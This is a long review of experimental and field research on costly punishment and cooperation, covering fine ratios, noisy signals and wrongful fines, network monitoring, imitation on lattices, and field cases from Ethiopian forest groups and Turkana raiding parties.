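The 1999 version also includes sessions in which nobody met the same person twice. Players contributed about as much as the strangers did, and they punished even in the final period, when a fine could no longer influence anyone's behaviour towards them. Fehr and Gächter attribute this punishment to anger. In a questionnaire, people rated their anger at someone who contributed 2. The median rating was 6 out of 7 when the others had contributed 14 to 18, and 4 when they had contributed 3 to 7. In *Altruistic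 Punishment in Humans* (2002), they again conclude that cooperation flourishes with such punishment and breaks down without it.

### How much a fine must hurt

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied how much a target lost for each token the punisher spent. Contributions rose steadily with this ratio. At high ratios, players contributed nearly everything and earned more than without punishment. Below a certain ratio, contributions declined much as they do when nobody can punish, and the option to punish could lower earnings.

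Nikiforakis and Normann tested ratios of one, two, three and four over ten rounds. Since a ratio of one failed to sustain contributions and a ratio of three has repeatedly sustained them in other experiments, the turning point must lie between one and three. In *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2005) studied ratios of one third, one and three among players who never met twice. Later researchers cite both experiments as evidence that harsher punishment raises contributions.

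Imperfect detection can bring punishment into this range if punishers pay for every attempt. With a ratio of three and half the attempts failing, a target loses only 1.5 tokens on average for each token the punisher spends, so punishment may stop working even if nobody is falsely accused.

### Signals that are sometimes wrong

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni kept the groups of four, the 20 tokens and the return of 0.4, but varied how accurately players saw each other's contributions. Their 192 participants in Bonn stayed in the same group for ten periods. Each player received a separate signal about each of the others' contributions, which was right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the session. A wrong signal showed a random other number between 0 and 20, so errors could hide a free-rider or make a contributor look like one. Each token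 spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and players received 10 extra tokens per period to spend on it.

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), 339 participants in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, contributing either all 20 tokens or none. Each full contribution gave every member 10 tokens. A public record showed a contributor as a non-contributor 10% of the time and always showed non-contributors correctly, so q = 1 and e = 0.1 in the notation used here. Because the record was public, the other two members saw the same error. Each token spent on punishment took either 3 or 6 tokens from the target.

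| Experiment | Wrong signals | Loss per token spent | Contribution, out of 20 | Lost to punishment | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grechenig and colleagues | none | no punishment | 9.2 | 0 | 35.5 |
| | none | 3 | 16.8 | 3.4 | 36.7 |
| | 10% | 3 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 35.5 |
| | 50% | no punishment | 8.8 | 0 | 35.3 |
| | 50% | 3 | 11.3 | 5.5 | 31.2 |
| Ambrus and Greiner | none | no punishment | 5.6 | 0 | 22.8 |
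| | none | 3 | 12.4 | 2.5 | 23.7 |
| | none | 6 | 17.6 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| | 10% of contributors | no punishment | 4.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| | 10% of contributors | 3 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 19.1 |
| | 10% of contributors | 6 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 23.5 |

Amounts are in tokens per player per period. "Lost to punishment" includes the fines players received and what they spent on fining others. With full contributions and no punishment, players would earn 42 in the first experiment and 30 in the second. The first row uses data from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

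When half the signals were wrong, punishment raised contributions by 2.5 tokens, which earned each player about 1.5 tokens, but it cost them 5.5 tokens. When 10% of signals were wrong, contributions stayed almost as high as with perfect information, but the errors kept earnings from improving over time. In the last five periods, players with accurate signals achieved 69% of the possible gain from cooperating, those with 90% accurate signals achieved 44%, and those who could not punish achieved about 35%.

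In Ambrus and Greiner's game, the same 10% rate of false accusations hurt more. Players with the weaker fine contributed more than twice as much as those without punishment, but earned about 3 tokens less. The difference in earnings could be due to chance in a comparison of group averages, although a regression on all the rounds supports it. With the stronger fine, players earned about as much as without punishment. A longer game does not seem to help, since earnings with punishment were about the same in rounds 31 to 50 as in rounds 11 to 30.

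As more players contribute, a larger share of those recorded as non-contributors are innocent. With the weaker fine, 48% of players contributed, and about 8% of those recorded as non-contributors were innocent. With the stronger fine, the figures were 80% and about 29%. If everyone contributed, everyone recorded as a non-contributor would be innocent. When records were accurate, groups that contributed fully both at the start and at the end did not punish at all. In the algebra for well-mixed populations, false accusations also continue after the defectors are gone.

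### Whether people hold back when in doubt

Grechenig and colleagues expected doubt to make players more reluctant to punish. They cite the legal maxim associated with William Blackstone that letting ten guilty people escape is better than making one innocent person suffer, but their players did not follow it.

| Accuracy of the signal | Share of opportunities in which players punished | Tokens spent when punishing | Average tokens spent per opportunity |
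|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 17.5% | 2.07 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 25.2% | 1.84 | 0.46 |

When signals were unreliable, players punished somewhat more mildly but twice as often. They punished more often partly because random signals make more people look like free-riders. Once the researchers accounted for how far each signal fell below the punisher's own contribution, the overall amount of punishment no longer differed between treatments. Players did trust the signals less, however. When half were wrong, the size of the apparent shortfall affected punishment only about a third as much as when all were right.

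Ambrus and Greiner found something similar with the weaker fine, where players spent more than twice as much on punishment when records could be wrong. Part of the increase fell on players whose record showed a contribution, who received about twice as many punishment points as when records were accurate. With the stronger fine, players recorded as non-contributors received about 1.7 points in total whether or not the records could be wrong.

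People seem more careful when they judge a dispute in which they have no stake than when they punish others in a public goods game. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), third parties decided whether to punish a player who might have taken money from another. Their decisions depended on the quality of the evidence but not on the size of the harm or the sanction. Players in a public goods game may be less careful because they are angry at having lost money themselves, or because the rules of the experiments differ in many other ways.

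A milder form of doubt arises when players see what others give but not what they could have given. The Anbara, an Aboriginal people with strict rules on sharing food, often eat while gathering, so much of what they collect is already digested when they return to camp. *Punishment, Cooperation, and Cheater Detection in "Noisy" Social Exchange* (Bornstein and Weisel, 2010) created this kind of doubt by varying how many tokens players could contribute, so a low contribution could come from a poor player or a selfish one.

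When everybody could see these endowments, punishment was highly effective. When endowments were private, players still spent about 60% as much on punishment, but it hardly raised contributions. Bornstein and Weisel found that the most and least cooperative members of each group differed significantly in how likely they were to be punished when endowments were public, but not when they were private. Players therefore held back to some extent when endowments were private, but the punishment they still paid for achieved little because they could not direct it at the least cooperative members.

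### What a wrongful fine does

In the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, players who had contributed less than the group average raised their next contribution by about 0.72 tokens for each punishment point they received. Those who had contributed the average or more lowered theirs by about 0.47 tokens per point. These estimates imply that punishment raises contributions only if at least about 39% of the points go to below-average contributors.

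The accuracy of the signals did not change how participants reacted to a given fine. Contributors did not forgive a fine even when it probably resulted from a mistake. When half the signals were wrong, participants who contributed at or above the average also cut their contributions by about 1.4 tokens more per period than with accurate signals, even after allowing for the fines they received.

Ambrus and Greiner's players reacted in the same way. Fines made non-contributors more likely to contribute in the next round and contributors less likely to do so. A fine discouraged contributors less when their record had been wrong, presumably because they could see the reason for it, but on balance it still discouraged them. The stronger fine discouraged contributors less than the weaker one.

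The models count the weaker deterrent and the cost of undeserved fines, but not the contributions lost when people fined unjustly give less afterwards. In Ambrus and Greiner's game, false accusations should have reduced the deterrent by only a tenth, because non-contributors were always shown as such. Yet with the weaker fine, earnings fell from 23.7 to 19.1.

This suggests that false accusations do more harm than missed defections, but the evidence is indirect. Grechenig and colleagues combined the two errors, and Ambrus and Greiner studied only one. A direct comparison would need groups that play the same game, with, say, 10% of free-riders shown as contributors in some groups and 10% of contributors shown as free-riders in others.

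### Free-riders who escape and fines that vary

The closest laboratory counterpart to pure missed detection is an experiment by Sousa (2010), in which a fine that players had imposed might not take effect. When enforcement was unlikely, the option to punish did not promote cooperation. Sousa concludes that people must see punishment carried out before they fear it. Under the condition qf > d from the algebra, rare enforcement also fails, unless the fine is large enough to compensate.

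Baumann and Friehe's results cast doubt on that last step. Potential offenders in their experiment responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction. If people generally behave this way, halving the detection probability and doubling the fine would change their behaviour, whereas it makes no difference in the models with average payoffs. Players who expect to escape may ignore the size of the fine.

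In *The cost of noise* (2021), players saw all contributions correctly. In the control group, each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target. In the other groups, a random draw set the amount, so players did not know how heavy their fines would be. According to the paper's title, random punishment "falls short of sustaining cooperation". Random fines might help punishers on the lattice, but people in the laboratory seem to respond less favourably to them.

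### Whether heavier fines or better information can help

The payoffs in these games determine how well a fine would deter players who cared only about their own earnings in the current period. In Ambrus and Greiner's game, a player saves 10 tokens by not contributing. A contributor still runs a 10% risk of being fined, so the others must take a total of 11.1 tokens from anyone recorded as a non-contributor to cancel the gain from not contributing. Players took 6.7 tokens on average at the weaker punishment ratio and 10.0 at the stronger one. The stronger fine probably worked better because players did not cut their spending on punishment enough to offset its greater effect per token.

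If everyone had contributed and punishers had imposed exactly the necessary fine, false accusations would have cost each player only about 1.3 to 1.5 of the 30 tokens. In practice, players with the stronger fine earned 23.5 tokens. They paid for more fines than necessary, including many against people with a clean record, and a fifth of players still did not contribute.

In the game of Grechenig and colleagues, heavier fines could not have made groups with 50% accuracy better off than groups without punishment. Full contribution would be the best choice only if the three other players together took at least about 1.26 tokens for every token by which a signal fell short of 20. Someone who always contributed everything would then lose about 6.6 tokens per period to undeserved fines and spend 2.2 on fining other innocent people. That would leave 33.2 tokens out of 42, less than the 35.3 that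 players earned without punishment.

At 90% accuracy, the same calculation leaves 41.1 tokens, while the players earned 35.5. They could therefore have made punishment very profitable at this accuracy by using the signals better, but at 50% the signals were too inaccurate for that. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that when information is poor, it is probably best to rule out sanctions, for example by requiring a high standard of proof.

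One way to use imperfect signals better is to require group members to agree before punishing. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, let group members vote on whether to punish someone. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether records were accurate or inaccurate. They attribute the gain mainly to fewer fines on contributors. But in the noisy six-person game of van Miltenburg and colleagues, punishment by consensus did not promote cooperation.

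Players can also leave punishment to a central authority. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), players could move between groups with different kinds of punishment. The popularity of central punishment depended on how well players could observe contributions and on whether cooperative players were being punished.

A group that knows its total output can tell that someone has held back without knowing who. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), players received noisy signals about individuals but saw the total exactly, and could commit to collective punishment if cooperation fell short of a target. Collective punishment does not require identifying the free-riders, but it punishes contributors along with them.

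Some experiments have let players pay for better information. The results of Grechenig and colleagues suggest how much it would be worth: moving from 50% to full accuracy raised earnings by 5.5 tokens per player per period, and moving from 90% to full accuracy raised them by 1.2. If everyone paid a fee smaller than the gain, all would be better off. But each player would do better still by letting the others pay, so paying for information creates the same second-order problem as punishing.

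### What these experiments cannot settle

Players in these experiments who spend a lot on punishment earn less than contributors who don't punish, but they stay in the group until the end and are not replaced by copies of more successful players. The experiments therefore measure how willing people are to punish, which the models take as given, but not whether that willingness would survive competition.

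These experiments indicate how strong the pressure against punishers might be. With accurate signals, the average player in the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues spent 0.84 tokens per period on punishment, or about 2% of earnings. With 50% accuracy, the figure was 1.38 tokens, or more than 4%. A cooperator in the same group who did not punish would save this amount. The saving would also last, because punishment did not fade as it does when free-riders disappear.

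The games are short compared with the simulations. The longest ran for 50 rounds, too few for slow processes to appear, such as the gradual replacement of punishers by cooperators who do not punish.

Groups of three to six people are also too small to have an interior and a border. Everyone can see and fine everyone else, so punishers cannot gain by clustering. The experimenters reshuffled the players' labels each round so that nobody could build a reputation, which removes the advantage that punishers have in models of indirect reciprocity.

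The temptation to free-ride was also stronger than in most of the lattice simulations. Contributing a token had a net cost of 0.6 in the four-player games and 0.5 in the three-player games, compared with 0.3 in lattice groups of five at r = 3.5. Weaker temptation would reduce the fine needed and the losses from mistakes, so signals that were too poor in these experiments might be good enough elsewhere.

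In *Reciprocity* (2010), Guala raises a broader objection. He accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but asks how much this tells us about why people cooperate outside them. Laboratory participants all have a cheap, anonymous, and obvious way to fine others, which many real groups lack.

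## Experiments on networks and observations of communities that police themselves

Punishers do well on a lattice because they keep the same few neighbours and because players copy neighbours who earn more. Experimenters have tested both of these assumptions by placing volunteers on networks and paying them according to their results. Studies of real communities provide evidence about a third assumption, that individual punishers bear the cost of watching and fining others.

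### Fixed neighbours, with and without fines

Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, recruited 225 students in China for 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player faced two opponents per round. In one treatment, the opponents changed at random every round. In another, players were arranged in a ring and always played the same two neighbours. The third used the same ring but added punishment as a third move. Cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the opponent 3, defecting gained the player 1 and took 1 from the opponent, and punishing cost the player 1 and took 4 from the opponent.

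| Median per player | Changing opponents | Fixed ring | Fixed ring with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent cooperating | 4% | 38% | 37% |
| Rounds spent defecting | 96% | 62% | 52% |
| Rounds spent punishing | not possible | not possible | 7% |
| Points per round | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.58 |

Keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation greatly. Adding punishment did not change the level of cooperation, but it eliminated the gain in earnings. After the first ten rounds, cooperation rose slowly on the ring without punishment and fell slowly on the ring with punishment, where cooperators were also less likely to have other cooperators beside them. Players mostly punished in rounds when they would otherwise have defected. For each opponent, switching from defection to punishment lowers the player's earnings by 2 points and the opponent's by 3, without adding any cooperation.

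With four fixed neighbours, as on the square lattice, median cooperation was 9% without punishment and about the same with it. When players could punish, the more cooperative ones earned less.

These results support local interaction as a source of cooperation, at least among very few neighbours, but they undermine the idea that fines add to it. Punishment in this game differs from that in the lattice models, though, where a punisher contributes and then fines the defectors it has just caught. Li's players had to choose between cooperating and punishing, so those who punished were more like punishing defectors. Players also all moved at once, so a punisher could only respond to earlier rounds. A neighbour who had just returned to cooperation could still lose 4 points, much like someone falsely accused.

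Li and colleagues suggest that punishment might work better if the fine were larger or if one side could punish without fear of retaliation. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) gives some support for the first suggestion. In its laboratory networks, cooperation spread from person to person under every set of rules, but it spread further and lasted longer when punishment cost the punisher little and the target a lot. The second suggestion has less support. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong punishers with weak ones and found that punishment brought no added benefit and sometimes made the partner more likely to defect and retaliate.

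### Who can see and fine whom

A network can also determine who sees whom. Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments*, had 264 students play a public goods game in groups of four with r = 1.6. Each player received 25 tokens per round, saw the group's total contribution, and could see and fine only the members the network linked them to. Taking one token from someone cost half a token. Players kept the same position in the network for 15 rounds, but the computer drew new groups every round.

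In the table, a link means that one player can see and fine another, so two players who can see and fine each other have two links. A player would earn 25 tokens if nobody contributed and 40 if everyone contributed all their tokens.

| Network | Links | Share of tokens contributed | Chance of punishment for contributing nothing | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches everyone | 12 | 56% | 48% | 31.6 |
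| One-way circle, each watching the next | 4 | 60% | 69% | 30.0 |
| Two-way circle | 8 | 55% | 42% | 28.6 |
| Star, with mutual watching between the centre and each other player | 6 | 51% | 47% | 30.7 |
| One guard watches the other three | 3 | 33% | 37% | 28.3 |
| Line, with nobody watching the first player | 3 | 25% | 25% | 27.6 |
| One-way circle of three, with one outsider | 3 | 38% | 51% | 28.1 |
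| Two-way circle of three, with one outsider | 6 | 45% | 18% | 30.4 |

In the first four networks, every player has at least one watcher. Groups in these networks contributed more than groups in the other four, and the number of links made little difference among them. The one-way circle produced the highest contributions, even though it has only a third of the possible links, which would cut the average fine by two-thirds if fines were fixed and misses were random. Players who were someone's only watcher punished free-riders more often, and when they punished, they took about 4.5 tokens more than players in the complete network did. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that people with many fellow watchers hold back because they don't know how much punishment the others will impose.

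People therefore adjust their fines to the number of other punishers, whereas most of the models use the same fine f for everyone. This adjustment can make up for poor detection if each free-rider has at least one watcher who knows that nobody else will act. It doesn't help with players whom nobody watches, such as the first player in the line, whom nobody could fine and who contributed only 20%.

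Unwatched players can also affect how others behave. In the one-way circle of four, players contributed 60% of their tokens. In the circle of three, each player still watched one person and had one watcher, but contributed only 38%. The outsider, whom no one watched, could free-ride safely, and the others knew it. Models with hidden defectors include the contributions those defectors withhold but leave out this discouraging effect on everyone else.

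In *Monitoring and punishment networks in a common-pool resource dilemma*, Shreedhar, Tavoni and Marchiori (2018) studied players who took from a shared resource instead of contributing to a pool. Groups in which everyone could watch and punish everyone else were the least efficient because they punished more. Well-connected networks with mutual watching also produced more antisocial punishment. Carpenter and colleagues, by contrast, found that complete monitoring gave the highest earnings, so its advantage seems to depend on the game.

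Neither experiment tests clustering, because all four players in Carpenter's groups shared one public good, whereas on a lattice the benefits are as local as the fines.

### Do people copy neighbours who earn more?

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment to measure the imitation rule directly. They placed 400 students in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice whose edges wrapped round. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds. Cooperating cost €0.10 per neighbour and gave each neighbour €0.30. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten the students moved to new random positions every round. Cooperation started at about 70% in both treatments and declined in the same way.

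At first, 62% of choices matched what players would do if they copied their best-earning neighbour, or kept their own strategy if it earned most. This share rose over time, but it overstates how much people imitated. In this game a defector earns €0.40 more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours, so a cooperator outearns a defector only if it has at least two more of them. The best earner nearby is usually a defector, and anyone who defects for another reason appears to be copying. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, raise the same problem about their experiment on a 13 × 13 lattice, where more than 70% of actions looked like copying the best. They also simulated players who did copy the best, using the same payoffs. Cooperation in the simulations ended at zero or close to 100%, never at the level they observed in people.

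The students in Traulsen's experiment often switched strategies for no visible reason. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, cooperators still switched 28% of the time and defectors 25% of the time. Of the 5,760 decisions with fixed neighbours, 1,400 came from defectors surrounded by defectors and only 45 from cooperators surrounded by cooperators. Such switching breaks up clusters. In the lattice simulations by Helbing and colleagues, a mutation rate of about 0.01 could be enough for defectors to take over the grid. The share of the students' choices that imitation could not explain fell by about 4% per round, but at that rate it would take about 95 rounds to fall from 38% to 1%.

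The students' copying was also noisy. Fitting the imitation rule to their choices, with payoffs in euros, gives K ≈ 0.83. A student gained €0.40 by defecting against the same neighbours, about half of K. In the lattice game at r = 3.8, a player gains 1.2 by defecting in all five groups, more than twice the usual K of 0.5. Relative to the gain from defecting, copying was therefore about five times noisier among the students than in the lattice game. This may matter less than the random switching, because punishers can still succeed in the equations of Wang and colleagues, which assume very noisy copying.

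In the largest experiment, players showed no sign of copying their neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 1,229 people play at the same time, 625 on a 25 × 25 lattice and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both. Players could see what their neighbours had done and earned, but the largest difference in earnings did not predict a player's next move.

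In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments on lattices, players' choices depended on their own last move and their neighbours' moves. A player who had just cooperated was more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated too. A player who had just defected hardly responded to the neighbours, or became slightly less cooperative when they cooperated. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, found it in all three lattice experiments they compared. They found no significant evidence that players copied the best earner or compared payoffs with one neighbour at a time. According to *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), simulated players who behave this way cooperate equally often with any network structure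 or with none.

A more recent experiment partly restores support for the imitation rule. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play on 4 × 4 lattices for 50 rounds. Some saw their neighbours' moves and earnings, while others saw only the moves. Cooperation fell from 50% to about 30% in both groups, but players who could see earnings reacted more strongly to differences in them. According to the fitted model, a neighbour's lead of 10 points multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.9 when earnings were visible and by about 1.3 when they were not. That is a large lead in a game that paid at most 24 points per round, and when the differences were small the two groups behaved alike. Grujić and Lenaerts add that players may have reacted emotionally to earning less, without meaning to copy anyone.

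### When fixed neighbours help

The ring in Li's experiment helped cooperation, but the lattices in the other experiments did not. Li and colleagues explain their result with a condition from earlier work, that the benefit of cooperating must exceed the total cost of cooperating with all neighbours, so the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed the number of neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts calculate this ratio from the four payoffs as (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S). The table also applies their formula to the other experiments.

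| Experiment | Neighbours | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ring | 2 | 2 | median 38% |
| Li and colleagues, four neighbours | 4 | 2 | median 9% |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | same as with changing neighbours |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | from 50% to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.7 | from 60% to about 30% |

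The condition holds in the last two rows, but cooperation still declined. In Grujić and Lenaerts's game, defectors also earned significantly more than cooperators. Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that the condition may need revision. In these experiments, having only two neighbours mattered more than a favourable ratio. This counts against the lattice models, in which a player has four nearest neighbours and its payoff depends on twelve other players.

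### What this means for the imitation rule

The general shape of the imitation rule still holds, since people who can see that a neighbour earns much more are more likely to switch. The rule is harder to defend when applied to punishers. A plain cooperator earns only slightly more than a punisher, 0.05 in the worked example with five players, and people in these experiments did not react to small differences. If they don't notice that punishers earn slightly less, imitation will hardly reduce the number of punishers. But punishers also recover on the lattice through imitation, by taking over sites from defectors who earn less. Weak imitation therefore removes much of the second-order problem, but also removes the lattice's solution to it.

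The effect of imperfect detection also depends on how players learn. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares several learning rules and concludes that only reinforcement learning reproduces all the experimental results. A reinforcement learner repeats actions that have given it high payoffs and abandons those that have not, regardless of its neighbours' payoffs. A defector who often escapes punishment would learn to keep defecting, so missed detection should still weaken deterrence. A punisher would learn from its own losses to stop punishing, which brings back the second-order problem.

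Conditional cooperators could even benefit from some missed defections, because they stop contributing when they see others defect. Carpenter and colleagues and Shreedhar and colleagues varied who could see whom and who could fine whom at the same time, so their results do not isolate this effect.

These experiments can show how individuals adjust over fifty rounds in a laboratory, but not which customs or dispositions spread through a population over generations, a process that some of the models are meant to describe.

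### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

In the field, people often have to watch one another before they can punish. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia, all in a programme to protect a mountain forest on which pastoralists in the Bale region depend. They used an economic game to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, and a survey to measure how much members monitored the forest. They then compared these measures with the state of each group's forest.

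Ethiopian groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was a key way these members enforced cooperation. A patrol takes time whether or not it meets anyone breaking the rules, so it resembles the watching fee. This evidence supports the assumption that monitoring is costly to the individuals who do it, and shows that many people do it anyway.

The study does not show that the fee is harmless in the long run, because the researchers compared groups at one time and did not track whether individuals who patrolled gradually stopped. Successful groups may also attract or encourage conditional cooperators, although the researchers also measured the forest itself, which makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to self-reports.

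Rustagi later examined cause and effect in the Ethiopian forests more closely, in a study of formal rules and civic capital. Cattle eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers, so rules against free-riding should help only the broadleaf trees. The study found this pattern, with the largest effect on the species that cattle browse most. The rules were not enough without civic-minded members. Survey and experimental data suggest that these members produced the effect by enforcing the rules, which deterred free-riders and made others more optimistic about what their neighbours would contribute.

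In the models, q is a property of the environment or of the defector, but in these forests it depends on how many hours people choose to patrol. If fewer members patrol, more offenders escape, and the remaining patrols deter less. A model that holds q fixed while punishers become rare therefore underestimates how quickly deterrence would weaken.

### Turkana warriors

*Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) studies the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central political authority. Warriors risk being killed when they raid other ethnic groups for cattle, while the whole community shares benefits such as safer grazing land. A warrior who stays behind or hangs back in battle is a free-rider, as in a public goods game.

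In a representative sample of 88 Turkana raids, the parties numbered several hundred men, most of whom were not kin and did not deal with each other daily. Some men deserted or showed cowardice, and the community punished them with collective beatings and fines. Turkana norms about warfare also benefited the whole ethnic group, about half a million people, sometimes at the expense of smaller groups within it.

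Local interaction in lattice models does not account for this cooperation, because no warrior could rely on having the same four neighbours on each raid. The community also shares the burden of punishing, whereas peer punishers each bear the cost of the fines they impose. Its sanctions are closer to the coordinated punishment in the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, or to a punishment fund that members support with effort instead of money.

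Detection also differs, because a warrior who runs away probably does so in front of several others, and one witness may be enough to start a discussion among the rest. If witnesses report independently, the chance that nobody reports the offence falls quickly as their number grows, to about 3% with five witnesses who each report half the time. But the community then makes one shared judgement, so a mistake leads everybody to punish the same innocent man or let the same coward go.

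People in real communities also know one another's past behaviour. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) ran games in four rural Colombian communities in which 496 people could give to, exploit or punish particular neighbours. They found evidence of both kinds of reciprocity, which the basic lattice models leave out.

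### Guala's objection and the replies

Guala uses field evidence to question what laboratory experiments on punishment show. He accepts the narrow reading of the experiments, that they measure how willing people are to punish, but rejects the wide reading, that they reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in everyday life. He argues that there is no evidence that costly punishment by individuals enforces cooperation in the small egalitarian societies that anthropologists have studied. Where people do solve cooperation problems, he says, they typically use institutions that coordinate punishment, lower its cost and give people reason to expect a long future together.

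In a 2012 commentary, *The social structure of cooperation and punishment*, Gintis and Fehr replied that coordinated punishment still depends on individuals who are willing to take part, and that costly punishment is rare because so many people are ready to impose it. In the models, too, fines become rare wherever punishers succeed. Once punishers have eliminated defectors from the lattice, an observer would see no fines.

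The Turkana evidence contradicts the claim that punishment plays no part in small-scale societies, but it supports Guala's point about institutions, because the community decides on sanctions together. The Ethiopian groups also have formal rules and organised membership. Neither case shows scattered individuals fining their neighbours on their own initiative and at their own expense, as the basic lattice models assume.

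Rare fines are consistent with both sides of this dispute, so counting them cannot settle it. Monitoring is more informative, because patrols take time even when nobody breaks the rules, whereas being ready to punish then takes almost no effort. Researchers could follow the same groups for several years, recording who patrols and whether those who stop are better off or lose standing with the others. That would show whether monitoring survives as an individual habit, as in the peer punishment models, or only where institutions share out the work.
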